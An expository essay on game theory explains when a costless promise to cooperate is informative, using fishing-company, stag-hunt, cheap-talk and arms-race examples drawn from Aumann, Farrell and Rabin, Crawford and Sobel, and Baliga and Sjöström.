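# Cheap talk and costly signals: when a promise to cooperate is informative

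## Games, messages and what makes a promise informative

In game theory, a promise to cooperate is a message that one party sends to another before either acts. The message is informative if it should change a rational listener's estimate of what the speaker will do. Suppose that two fishing companies share a lake, and each promises to keep its boats off the spawning ground if the other does the same. Both then send their boats out at night, when neither can see where the other's go. Whether either company has learned anything from the other's promise depends on what each stands to gain, what it loses by making the promise, and whether a company that did not intend to cooperate would have made the same promise. The same question arises when AI developers announce restraint to rivals and governments that cannot see most of what happens inside their laboratories.

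### Two games

The usual model of the companies' problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates (stays off the fishing ground) or defects (fishes it). The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four numbers have conventional letters. T (temptation) is the 5 a player gets by exploiting a cooperator, R (reward) the 3 each gets if both cooperate, P (punishment) the 1 each gets if both defect, and S (sucker) the 0 an exploited cooperator gets. The exact values matter little for the basic problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the ordering T > R > P > S.

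A best reply is the move that pays a player most, given what the other does. If the other company stays off the ground, fishing there pays 5 and staying off pays 3. If the other company fishes, fishing pays 1 and staying off pays 0. Fishing, the defecting move, is therefore the best reply to either move. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves in which each is a best reply to the other. Here only mutual defection qualifies, although both companies would prefer the 3 each they would get if both stayed off.

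The stag hunt changes one thing, which is that R now exceeds T. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses these payoffs (Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*):

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so the game has two equilibria, and both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt stag. But a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects only 2 from hunting stag, against a certain 3 from hunting hare, and so will hunt hare. Doubt about the other hunter is the obstacle to cooperation here, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma a player would defect even if certain of what the other would do.

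An outsider cannot always tell from the money which of the two games two people are playing, because the payoffs are supposed to count everything a player cares about, including conscience and next year's catch. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) interpret the experimental evidence as suggesting that people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes treat it as a coordination game, in which each wants to cooperate if, and only if, the other does.

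Skyrms shows that repetition can have the same effect without any appeal to conscience. Suppose that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a 0.6 chance of another, and that a player can either always defect or cooperate conditionally, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then always defecting. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, two conditional cooperators each earn 3 a round for an expected 2.5 rounds, or 7.5. A player who always defects against a conditional cooperator earns 5 once and then 1 a round for an expected 1.5 more rounds, or 6.5. Against a player who always defects, always defecting earns 2.5 and conditional cooperation earns 1.5. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself, and the repeated game is a stag hunt.

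A listener may know the public facts and still not know how the speaker ranks the outcomes. Game theorists call this private information the player's type. One type, the conditional cooperator, prefers to cooperate if the other player does, while another, the exploiter, prefers to defect against a cooperator.

"I will cooperate if you do" is, on its face, a statement about the speaker's type, true of a conditional cooperator and false of an exploiter. But the listener needs to know what the speaker will do tonight, and type alone does not determine that. Neither company can wait to see where the other's boats go, so neither can make its move depend on the other's. The sentence can mean at most "I will cooperate if I expect you to". Two conditional cooperators may both say this honestly and still both fish the spawning ground, because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

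If the players took turns and could see each other's moves, the stag hunt would no longer be difficult, because the first hunter could set out for the stag knowing that the second would follow. This would not help in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the second player would still answer cooperation by defecting, to get 5 instead of 3. The first player would foresee this and defect.

### Predictions, promises and binding commitments

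When a company announces "we will stay off the ground", it may be doing any of three easily confused things.

The company may be making a prediction. When it says "Our boats will probably be in port all month, because two engines have failed", it is reporting what it expects. If the mechanics work fast and the boats go out after all, the company was mistaken but has wronged nobody.

When a speaker makes a promise, the speaker owes the listener an obligation. Philosophers have found this odd because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of promises, the speaker seems to create the obligation just by speaking. Hume compared this to transubstantiation. But the obligation doesn't by itself give the speaker an incentive to keep the promise. A company that doesn't care about keeping its word and expects no punishment for breaking it faces the same four payoffs after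 promising as before.

A binding commitment changes those payoffs or removes an option. The company might sell its nets, or deposit a bond that it forfeits if a patrol finds its boats on the fishing ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of Cortez, who burned his ships in full view of the Aztecs and so could no longer retreat. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, as described above, do not allow binding agreements, so a player who finds a way to make one has changed the game.

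None of the three is informative just because of the kind of statement it is. The rival may learn a good deal from the remark about the engines, even though it carries no obligation, and nothing from a solemn promise.

### Measuring what a promise tells

Suppose a listener hears from one of 200 companies, 100 of which will cooperate. Before the company says anything, the listener's belief that it will cooperate is 1/2. If 90 of the cooperators and 90 of the defectors promise to cooperate, half of the 180 companies that promise will cooperate, so a promise leaves the belief at 1/2. If 90 cooperators but only 30 defectors promise, 90 of those 120 companies will cooperate, so a promise raises the belief to 3/4.

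This is Bayes' rule. Write *q* for the listener's belief before the message, *a* for the probability that a speaker who will cooperate makes the promise, and *b* for the probability that a speaker who will defect makes it. Then

belief after a promise = *qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*).

The rule is simpler when stated in odds. The odds that the speaker will cooperate after making the promise equal the odds before it multiplied by *a*/*b*, the likelihood ratio. If this ratio equals 1, the promise is uninformative, however warmly the speaker words it. In the second case above, the ratio is 3, so the promise changes even odds to three to one.

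How common promises are doesn't matter by itself, because rates of 9% and 3% change the listener's belief exactly as much as rates of 90% and 30%. The listener's starting belief matters a great deal. Someone who gave the speaker only a 1 in 10 chance of cooperating would raise it to 1 in 4 on hearing the same promise. If swindlers promise more readily than honest people do, the ratio falls below 1 and a promise is a reason for suspicion.

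Silence is also informative. In the second case, 10 cooperators and 70 defectors say nothing, so a listener who hears no promise should lower their estimate of the chance of cooperation to 1/8.

The hard part in practice is knowing *a* and *b*. In a game-theoretic model, the listener works them out from the speaker's strategy, which the equilibrium specifies. Outside the model, someone has to estimate them from a record of who promised and what they then did, or from an argument about who would have had reason to promise.

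### How much belief is enough

A promise can be informative and still not give the listener a good enough reason to cooperate. If *p* is the listener's belief that the speaker will cooperate, the listener does at least as well by cooperating when

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* ≥ *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*.

With Skyrms's payoffs this reduces to 4*p* ≥ 3, so the threshold is 3/4. The promise that raised the listener's belief from 1/2 to 3/4 therefore makes the listener exactly indifferent between hunting stag and hunting hare. If slightly more of the defectors had promised, the promise would still have raised the listener's belief, but the listener should have kept hunting hare.

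Other stag hunts require a more informative promise. Farrell and Rabin discuss one in which a hunter gets 9 from a shared stag, 8 from hunting rabbits while the other hunts the stag, 7 if both hunt rabbits, and 0 from hunting the stag alone. The threshold is 7/8, so a listener who starts at 1/2 would need a promise that cooperators make seven times as often as defectors do.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no level of confidence that the other player will cooperate makes cooperating the better choice. A player who is three-quarters sure of the other's cooperation expects 2.25 from cooperating and 4 from defecting. At a belief of 1/2, the figures are 1.5 and 3, so the advantage of defecting grows from 1.5 to 1.75 as the belief rises. An exploiter who believes your promise has, if anything, more reason to take advantage of you. The value of an informative promise therefore depends on the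 listener's type as well as the speaker's, and when both players make promises, each is both speaker and listener.

### Free messages, costly ones, and babbling

Farrell and Rabin define cheap talk as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. "Cheap" refers only to the direct cost of sending them. If the listener acts on a false message, the results may harm everyone, including the speaker, which is one reason speakers do not always lie. A costly signal is an act or statement whose expected cost depends on the sender's type or later actions, so listeners can use it to tell senders apart.

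In *Signaling Games* (2007), the economist Joel Sobel illustrates the range with everyday examples. A telephone message from an old friend takes almost no effort to leave, and the friend can say anything in it. The framed degree on a doctor's wall is different because a doctor who misrepresents her credentials faces large penalties. In Michael Spence's model of costly signalling, the best known, able workers get more education than others because they find it easier, and employers infer ability from education.

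In a game with messages, an equilibrium specifies what each type of speaker says and what the listener does on hearing each message. Neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the listener's beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same message, so the listener learns nothing about the speaker's type. In a separating equilibrium, different types send different messages, so the listener learns the type exactly. Many cases fall between these two, including the case of 90% and 30%.

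If every type promises, silence never occurs, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to infer from it, which helps keep pooling stable. Sobel constructs a pooling equilibrium for the job market by letting employers assume the worst of anyone who sends an unexpected signal. The same construction works for promises. Every company, including exploiters, may promise restraint simply because each expects its rivals to assume that any company that refuses is an exploiter.

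In a babbling equilibrium, the speaker's message is unrelated to the speaker's type, and the listener ignores it. When messages don't directly affect payoffs, such an equilibrium always exists, provided the game has an equilibrium at all. If the listener will ignore every message, all messages give the speaker the same payoff, so the speaker may as well choose one at random. By Bayes' rule, a random message doesn't change the listener's belief, so ignoring it is a best reply. Sobel points out that this holds even if the two parties want exactly the same thing.

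The argument depends on talk being free. If messages are costly, a speaker who expects the listener to ignore them is not indifferent between them and will send the least costly one. If that message differs from one type of speaker to another, the choice reveals the speaker's type.

A babbling equilibrium can exist without being likely. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd when the speaker has no motive to lie and the two parties share a language. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. This seems to be how people listen, but it only helps if the answer is reassuring. In some games, babbling is the only equilibrium. Lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of a sender who wants the receiver to take the same action whatever the truth is.

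A promise to cooperate resembles that example, since the exploiter and the conditional cooperator both want the listener to cooperate. On the most sceptical view, which the game theorist Robert Aumann defended even for the stag hunt, a costless promise to cooperate is uninformative because every type of speaker would make it. A more hopeful view is that costless talk is informative when the interests of speaker and listener overlap, because the speaker then has less to gain by misleading the listener. Others think that honesty requires costly signals or handicaps that a dishonest sender could not bear. On the remaining view, a costless promise can be informative if the speaker would lose something by breaking it, because only the cost of breaking a promise matters, not the cost of making it.

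## The view that a costless promise to cooperate tells the listener nothing

This view is easiest to understand when one fishing company speaks and the other only listens. Before nightfall, the speaker can radio that it will keep its boats off the spawning ground. The call costs nothing, and neither company learns what the other did until morning. The speaker is either a conditional cooperator or an exploiter, and only the speaker knows which. The listener is a conditional cooperator, since an exploiter would fish no matter what it heard.

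### Why both types make the promise

The money payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the prisoner's dilemma. An exploiter cares only about the money. Suppose a conditional cooperator dislikes cheating a cooperator so much that it values doing so at 2 instead of 5. The speaker's payoffs are then as follows.

| Speaker's type and move | Listener cooperates | Listener defects |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator, cooperates | 3 | 0 |
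| Conditional cooperator, defects | 2 | 1 |
| Exploiter, cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Exploiter, defects | 5 | 1 |

The two types prefer different actions, but in every row the speaker does better if the listener cooperates. So if a promise makes the listener at all more likely to cooperate, both types will promise.

Suppose that 40 of every 100 companies are conditional cooperators. All 100 promise to cooperate, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a listener who hears the promise still gives the speaker at most a 40% chance of cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperating is worthwhile for a conditional cooperator only if it thinks the other company has at least a 50% chance of cooperating. Both companies therefore fish, even when both are conditional cooperators and would have preferred payoffs of 3 each to 1 each.

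Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, prove that even a code in which the two types say different things cannot change what the listener does. The proof applies to the two companies as follows.

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which speakers use two messages, and the listener cooperates with probability *h* after one and with a higher probability *h*′ after the other.
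2. Take any speaker who sends the less effective message and then makes some move. Let *u*(C) be its payoff from that move if the listener cooperates, and *u*(D) its payoff if the listener defects. It expects *h* *u*(C) + (1 − *h*) *u*(D).
3. The speaker could send the more effective message and still make the same move. Messages are free, so only the listener's probability of cooperating changes, and the speaker's expected payoff rises by (*h*′ − *h*)(*u*(C) − *u*(D)).
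4. Both factors are positive, *h*′ − *h* by assumption and *u*(C) − *u*(D) because the speaker does better in every row of the table if the listener cooperates. The speaker therefore gains by switching messages, so this was not an equilibrium after all.

In equilibrium, then, every message that speakers actually send leads the listener to cooperate with the same probability. This holds however many types of speaker there are, however common each type is, and whatever words they use. The proof assumes only that every type wants the listener to cooperate, whatever the speaker plans to do, and that the listener has just two moves.

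A costless promise can still change the listener's belief, as long as it does not change the listener's decision. Suppose 80 of 100 companies are conditional cooperators, and each company promises in either solemn or plain words. If 45 conditional cooperators and 5 exploiters choose the solemn words, and 35 and 15 choose the plain ones, the listener's belief is 0.9 after a solemn promise and 0.7 after a plain one. Both are above 1/2, so the listener cooperates either way and no speaker has a reason to change its wording. This pattern is fragile, because exploiters would all make solemn promises if they suspected that listeners trusted those even slightly more.

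An example from Baliga and Morris shows how much depends on what the uncooperative type wants. Two firms that do business together must each decide whether to invest in new software. Investing costs a firm 90, and it gets 100 back only if the other firm invests too. There is a 1/5 chance that the speaker's cost is 110, in which case it will never invest. Without talk, a listener that invested would gain 10 with probability 4/5 and lose 90 with probability 1/5, an expected loss of 10, so it doesn't invest.

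Now suppose that each firm's investment also changes the other's profit by a small amount *x*, whatever the other does. If *x* is −1, a high-cost speaker would rather the listener did not invest, so it has no reason to lie. There is then an equilibrium in which the speaker reports its costs truthfully and both firms invest when those costs are low. If *x* is +1, a high-cost speaker wants the listener to invest and will claim to have low costs, and neither firm invests in any equilibrium. Each low-cost firm would get 11 from joint investment instead of 9, but the firms can no longer use the speaker's message to coordinate on it.

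### Aumann's stag hunt

In both examples, the listener can't rely on the promise because the speaker may be a type that never cooperates. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a promise can be worthless even when everyone knows that no such types exist. His game is the stag hunt with a threshold of 7/8, which Farrell and Rabin tell as a story about two hunters, Artemis and Calliope.

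| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

As in Skyrms's stag hunt, there is one equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and another in which both hunt rabbits. Compared with hunting rabbits, hunting stag raises Artemis's payoff by 1 if Calliope also hunts stag and lowers it by 7 if Calliope does not, so Artemis needs to be at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will hunt stag before doing so herself.

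Suppose Artemis and Calliope have agreed to hunt stag, but Artemis has doubts about Calliope and has decided to hunt rabbits. She still wants the agreement, because if Calliope keeps it, Artemis has the rabbits to herself and gets 8, but if Calliope hunts rabbits too, Artemis gets only 7. Artemis would therefore have agreed whether or not she meant to hunt stag. Calliope can work this out, so the agreement should leave her exactly as doubtful as before, and Artemis can reason the same way about Calliope. Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 1998, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*).

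Aumann argues that an agreement to play an equilibrium is not necessarily self-enforcing, even though neither party gains by breaking it if the other keeps it. In his view, this gives Artemis a reason to hunt stag only if she already expects Calliope to hunt stag, and Calliope's agreement is no evidence that she will.

The argument impressed John Harsanyi, who with Reinhard Selten had developed a theory of how players choose between equilibria. They had given weight both to which equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff and to which is less risky. The less risky equilibrium is called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, it is the equilibrium whose move does better on average against an opponent equally likely to make either move. Here that move is hunting rabbits, which earns an average of 7.5, compared with 4.5 for hunting stag. Charness reports that by 1993, after further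 thought about Aumann's arguments, Harsanyi wanted to use risk dominance alone.

Aumann's argument does not apply to every stag hunt. In the version that Skyrms uses, a hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, and so gains nothing by persuading the other to hunt stag. Artemis is tempted to make a false promise only because she gets an extra 1 when Calliope leaves her the rabbits.

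### Self-committing and self-signalling promises

Farrell and Rabin give a listener two tests for a statement of intent. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out when she thinks the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if she would want the listener to believe it only when it is true.

They illustrate both with two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat dinner together and can choose between several equally good restaurants. Each gets 3 if they meet and 0 if they go to different restaurants. Susan says she is going to Eatery 2. Her statement is self-committing because, if she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects to find him there and so wants to go there. It is also self-signalling because, if she were really going to Eatery 1, she would not want him to believe it, since she would then eat alone. Roberto therefore has good reason to believe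 her.

In a two-move game, the payoffs determine whether a promise to cooperate meets both conditions. In a stag hunt or a coordination game, the listener's best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate, so the promise is self-committing if *R* > *T*. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives the speaker a higher payoff whatever the listener believes, so the promise is never self-committing. In all of these games, a speaker who means to cooperate wants the listener to cooperate too. The promise is therefore self-signalling if a speaker who means to defect does not want the listener to cooperate, which is the case if *T* ≤ *P*. Baliga and Morris count the promise as self-signalling even when *T* = *P*. In the restaurant example, "cooperating" means going to Eatery 2 and "defecting" means going to Eatery 1.

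| Game | *R* | *T* | *P* | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 1 | No | No |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 9 | 8 | 7 | Yes | No |
| Skyrms's stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes, by a tie |
| Choosing a restaurant | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

Everyone in this debate accepts that a promise must be self-committing to be credible, but they disagree about whether that is enough. According to Lo's *Language and Coordination Games* (2007), Joseph Farrell proposed that listeners should believe any self-committing statement about what the speaker plans to do, while Aumann held that the statement must also be self-signalling.

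### Farrell's reply: has the speaker already decided?

Farrell knew of Aumann's argument from personal communication and replied to it in 1988, two years before Aumann's chapter appeared. He thought it mattered whether the speaker chooses her move before or after she speaks.

Suppose first that Artemis has already set her snares for rabbits when she meets Calliope. She can no longer change her move, but she wants Calliope to hunt stag, because Artemis gets 8 instead of 7 if Calliope does. So she says that she is hunting stag. She would say the same if she had gone after the stag. Calliope knows this, so she learns nothing from what Artemis says. Farrell granted that Aumann's criticism was compelling in this case.

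Suppose that Artemis speaks first and decides what to hunt afterwards. If she expects Calliope to believe her, she expects Calliope to hunt stag. Her best move is then to hunt stag too, which brings her 9 rather than the 8 she would get from rabbits, so she has no reason to deceive Calliope. Charness quotes Farrell as saying that in this case "matters are rather unclear". Farrell and Rabin later wrote that they saw the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that cheap talk would still do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate on stag. Charness tested both orders in the laboratory and found that the order mattered.

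If Farrell is right, the promise has an effect that the Bayes' rule calculation for the fishing companies omits. That calculation treats the speaker's later move as a fact that the promise may or may not reveal, but if Artemis has not yet decided, there is no such fact. Farrell and Rabin point out that talking about intentions can change the speaker's own incentives, because it changes what she expects the listener to do. If every hunter says "stag", the word does not distinguish one hunter from another, but saying it might still lead them all to hunt stag.

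Schlag and Vida (2013) formalized the reply in *Commitments, Intentions, Truth and Nash Equilibria*. They assume that a listener believes a speaker whenever possible, which requires that every statement the speaker could have made would also have been true and believable. When Artemis talks before choosing, both "stag" and "rabbits" meet this standard, because if Calliope believes her, she will hunt the animal Artemis named, and Artemis will then want to hunt it too. Artemis can therefore say "stag" and be sure of 9. When she talks after choosing, she would say "stag" even if she had already set her snares for rabbits, so Calliope cannot safely believe it. In that case, talk rules out none of the game's equilibria.

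Farrell's reply has to assume that the speaker is already confident that the listener will trust her. Otherwise, speaking first does not remove her motive to lie. In the model, Artemis hunts stag after promising to do so only if she is at least 7/8 sure that Calliope will believe her and act on it. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance of this, and that Calliope will otherwise ignore her and hunt rabbits. Artemis then expects 4.5 from keeping her promise and 7.5 from breaking it. If she had told Calliope she would hunt rabbits, and Calliope had believed her, she would have got only 7. So she makes the promise and breaks it, even though she spoke before deciding. Baliga and Morris describe this as the situation in which Aumann's criticism has force. Schlag and Vida assume in their model that the listener trusts the speaker.

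Without the assumption, talking first does not guarantee a good result. *Believing When Credible* (Schlag and Vida, 2020) gives an example with two possible messages. After one, both hunters hunt rabbits. After the other, each hunts stag with probability 7/8, which makes the other indifferent between stag and rabbits. The speaker sends the second message because it gives her an expected payoff of 7.875 instead of 7. Both hunters are playing best replies and the messages affect what they do, but the hunters still fail to hunt the stag together nearly a quarter of the time.

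Farrell's reply also offers no protection against exploiters. An exploiter who speaks before choosing is in much the same position as Artemis with her snares already set, because it will defect whatever the listener believes. In Baliga and Morris's software example, the speaker talks before choosing, but when *x* is +1 no firm invests in any equilibrium. If fewer than one speaker in ten had high costs, the listener could reasonably take the risk, and talk might then help the low-cost firms settle on investing together, but it still would not help the listener avoid the high-cost ones.

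The same problem arises if the listener doesn't know which game the speaker is playing. McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, studies two players who each decide whether to enter a market. Staying out is the cooperative move, and one player can say what she intends to do. In one version of the payoffs, *R* is 4, *P* is 2, *S* is 0, and *T* is either 6, which makes a prisoner's dilemma, or 1, which makes a stag hunt. The speaker knows which game it is, but the listener knows only the odds. If both players knew they were in the stag hunt, a promise to stay out would be self-committing and self-signalling. But a speaker in the prisoner's dilemma would make the same promise, and McDaniel concludes that in a single play, messages should not affect the outcome.

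### Where the argument stops

The proof for the two fishing companies assumes that only one of them talks. Baliga and Morris show that its conclusion can fail when both do. In their example, *x* is +1 and each firm's cost of investing is 10, 90 or 110, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The firms speak at the same time, and each says one of two arbitrary words, "white" or "blue". Firms with the lowest or highest cost say "white", and firms with the middle cost say "blue". If the words differ, neither firm invests. If both say "blue", both invest. If both say "white", a firm invests only if it has the lowest cost.

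No firm gains by switching to the other word. A high-cost firm never invests and only wants the other to, so it says "white", which gets the other to invest with probability 1/2, compared with 1/3 for "blue". A middle-cost firm invests only if it is at least 9/10 sure that the other will, and only a match on "blue" makes it that sure, so it says "blue". A low-cost firm needs much less certainty and does better with "white". Each firm therefore learns something useful about the other, even though every type wants the other to invest. But "white" is hardly a promise, since both the firms most eager to invest and the firms that never will say it. Two rivals seem unlikely to arrive at this code by simply telling each other what they intend.

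The proof can also fail if the listener has more than two moves. Speakers may then all rank the moves in the same order but differ in how willing they are to gamble between the best and the worst, so different types of speaker may choose different messages. Baliga and Morris call this kind of communication very fragile. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel described a related effect in 1982, in which a speaker whose interests partly conflict with the listener's can still convey some rough information.

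A more important restriction is that the companies meet only once, though repeated meetings alone would not make a promise informative. In Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a company that always defects earns 6.5 against a conditional cooperator and 2.5 against another defector, so it wants its rival to cooperate and will say whatever encourages this. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that compete on output. If one proposes that both cut back, the proposal is self-committing, but a firm that plans to cheat would also want its rival to accept, because it would profit until the rival found out.

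They add that such a proposal would be self-signalling if a cheat ended up sufficiently worse off than if nobody had tried to cooperate. On the lake, the cheat earns 5 in the first round and can expect 1.5 more rounds. To bring its total down to 2.5, the rival would have to make it lose about 1.7 in each of those rounds. If the rival only goes back to fishing, the cheat still earns 1 per round. The rival would need some further punishment, and the argument that promises are uninformative assumes that there is none.

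This view also assumes that nobody minds lying. Minding lying is different from the conditional cooperator's dislike of cheating, which it would feel even if it had promised nothing. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, and say they assume a ruthless speaker only for their analysis. An exploiter whose promise has persuaded the listener gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If breaking its word troubled it by more than the difference of 2, it would promise to stay off the spawning ground and then do so.

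## The view that costless talk informs when interests overlap

An exploiter's promise is worthless because exploiters and conditional cooperators want the same thing from the listener. In other conversations, what the speaker wants the listener to do depends on what the speaker knows. A ship's mechanic wants the captain to sail if the engine is sound and to stay in port if it is cracked. The captain can therefore believe either report, even though both are costless to make. Many speakers fall between the mechanic and the exploiter, wanting roughly but not exactly what the listener wants. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a speaker can convey.

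### Why a biased speaker has to be vague

Suppose a fishing fleet has surveyed the stock in a lake and reports to the council that sets the quota. The stock θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and only the fleet knows its value. The council wants the quota *a* to equal the stock, so its loss is (*a* − θ)². The fleet wants the quota to exceed the stock by a fixed bias *b*, so its loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)². Both know that *b* is 1/20 in this example.

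The fleet cannot credibly report the exact stock. If the council believed exact reports, a fleet that had found a stock of 0.50 would report 0.55 and get the quota it wanted.

The fleet can credibly say roughly how large the stock is. Suppose it can get either of two quotas, depending on what it says. At one stock level it is indifferent between them, because its ideal quota is halfway between the two. It prefers the lower quota if there are fewer fish than that, and the higher quota if there are more. The stock levels that lead to any one quota therefore form an unbroken interval, and the fleet can credibly tell the council only which interval the stock is in.

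The same indifference determines how long the intervals are. The council, told only the interval, sets the quota at its midpoint. Take two neighbouring intervals of lengths *v* and *w*, with *v* the lower. At the cut between them the fleet's ideal quota is *b* above the cut, and it must be equally far from both midpoints. So *v*/2 + *b* = *w*/2 − *b*, which gives *w* = *v* + 4*b*. Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length *w*₁, then *N* intervals have a total length of *Nw*₁ + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this must equal 1. Since *w*₁ has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

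2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 1/20, the left-hand side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the fleet can distinguish at most three levels of stock. From lowest to highest, the three intervals have lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15.

| Report | Stock is between | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 2/15 | 1/15 |
| Middle | 2/15 and 7/15 | 3/10 |
| High | 7/15 and 1 | 11/15 |

A fleet at the lower cut has found a stock of exactly 2/15, so its ideal quota is 2/15 + 1/20, or 11/60. Saying "low" brings a quota of 4/60, and saying "middle" brings one of 18/60. Both quotas miss the ideal by 7/60, so the fleet is indifferent between the two messages, as it should be at a cut.

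The fleet is most precise when its report goes against its own bias. "Low" narrows the stock to a small range, while "high" covers more than half of all possible stocks. Even so, the three reports reduce the council's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.016. The fleet gains by the same amount, because it too suffers when the quota varies at random around the stock. It would gain still more if it could bind itself to tell the exact truth. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, points out that a speaker can be worse off because it cannot make such a commitment.

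As the bias grows, the reports get coarser. Two intervals require 4*b* < 1, so once *b* reaches 1/4 the council learns nothing, even though both sides still want a higher quota when there are more fish. Exact reporting is possible only when *b* is zero. Crawford and Sobel proved that reports take this interval form for a much wider class of preferences. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, but the theorem was right.

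Interests may overlap somewhat even when the speaker always wants the same response. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example due to Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, knows how much each is worth to the buyer, and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The buyer learns nothing from "These are excellent", since the seller would say it whatever they were worth. But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky questions how robust this result is, because a seller who secretly earned slightly more on one good might recommend that one whatever its quality.

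### Intentions and the arms race

The size of the fish stock is a fact about the world, but the same analysis would apply to a fact about the speaker, such as how much a company pays for fuel. In both cases the speaker reports a fact and the listener acts. A promise to cooperate concerns the speaker's own future action, and the speaker may want the listener to cooperate whatever that action turns out to be. Crawford treats talk about private information and talk about intentions as separate problems, and considers talk about intentions more important in most applications.

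Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, found a case in which costless messages also help convey intentions. Two countries must each decide whether to buy new weapons, without seeing what the other does. If neither arms, both get 0. A country that stays unarmed while the other arms loses a lot, say 120. Each country's cost of arming is known only to itself, and we can suppose that any cost from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A country that arms alone gains a slight advantage, worth about 0.18.

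A country whose cost of arming is below 0.18 will arm whatever it expects the other country to do. Fewer than 1 in 500 countries have a cost this low, and for the rest the game is a stag hunt.

But no country can be sure that the other will stay unarmed. A 0.18% chance of losing 120 is an expected loss of about 0.21, which, together with the advantage of arming alone, leads every country with a cost below 0.39 to arm. The chance of meeting an armed opponent is then 0.39%, so countries with costs up to 0.65 arm too, and this raises the chance enough that those with costs up to 0.95 follow. After fewer than thirty such steps, countries with a cost of 100 also arm. Without talk, the only equilibrium is an arms race that is certain to happen, though every country would rather that neither armed than that both did.

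Baliga and Sjöström give the exact condition under which this contagion reaches every country, however rare the committed armers are. For every cost *c*, the share of countries with costs below *c*, multiplied by the loss from being caught unarmed, must be at least *c*. Here the product is 1.2*c*, so the condition holds. If countries with low costs were scarce enough, the contagion would stop spreading. It also depends on each country being unsure of the other's cost, so it would not start if everyone knew one country's cost.

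Now suppose both countries announce either "Dove" or "Hawk" at the same time before they decide whether to arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is still certain if countries with low arming costs say "Hawk" and the rest say "Dove". Their solution uses a less obvious code, which works as follows with the numbers above.

| Type of country | Share | Cost of arming | Says | Arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
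| Very tough | 8% | Below 8 | Dove | Always |
| Fairly tough | 2% | 8 to 10 | Hawk | If the other says Dove |
| Normal | 90% | Above 10 | Dove | If the other says Hawk |

If both countries say "Hawk", neither arms, because each has revealed that it is not committed to arming. If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both arm.

Very tough countries say "Dove" because it gives them a 90% chance of facing an unarmed opponent, compared with 2% if they say "Hawk". Normal countries say it because "Hawk" would nearly always get them into an arms race. Fairly tough countries value certainty more, so they say "Hawk", which gives up most of their chances of peace but always lets them know what the other country will do next. They only slightly prefer honesty, though. A country with a cost of 9 loses 8.82 on average by saying "Hawk" and 8.84 by saying "Dove" and arming anyway.

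After both countries say "Dove", each believes there is an 8 in 98 chance that the other will arm. A country facing that risk arms if its cost of arming is below 9.96. But countries with costs between 8 and 10 have all said "Hawk", so those that said "Dove" have costs either below 8 or above 10, and the contagion stops. Talk turns a certain arms race into an 81% chance that neither country arms, a 14% chance that only one does and a 5% chance that both do. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the chance of anyone arming can be made arbitrarily small if committed armers are rare enough.

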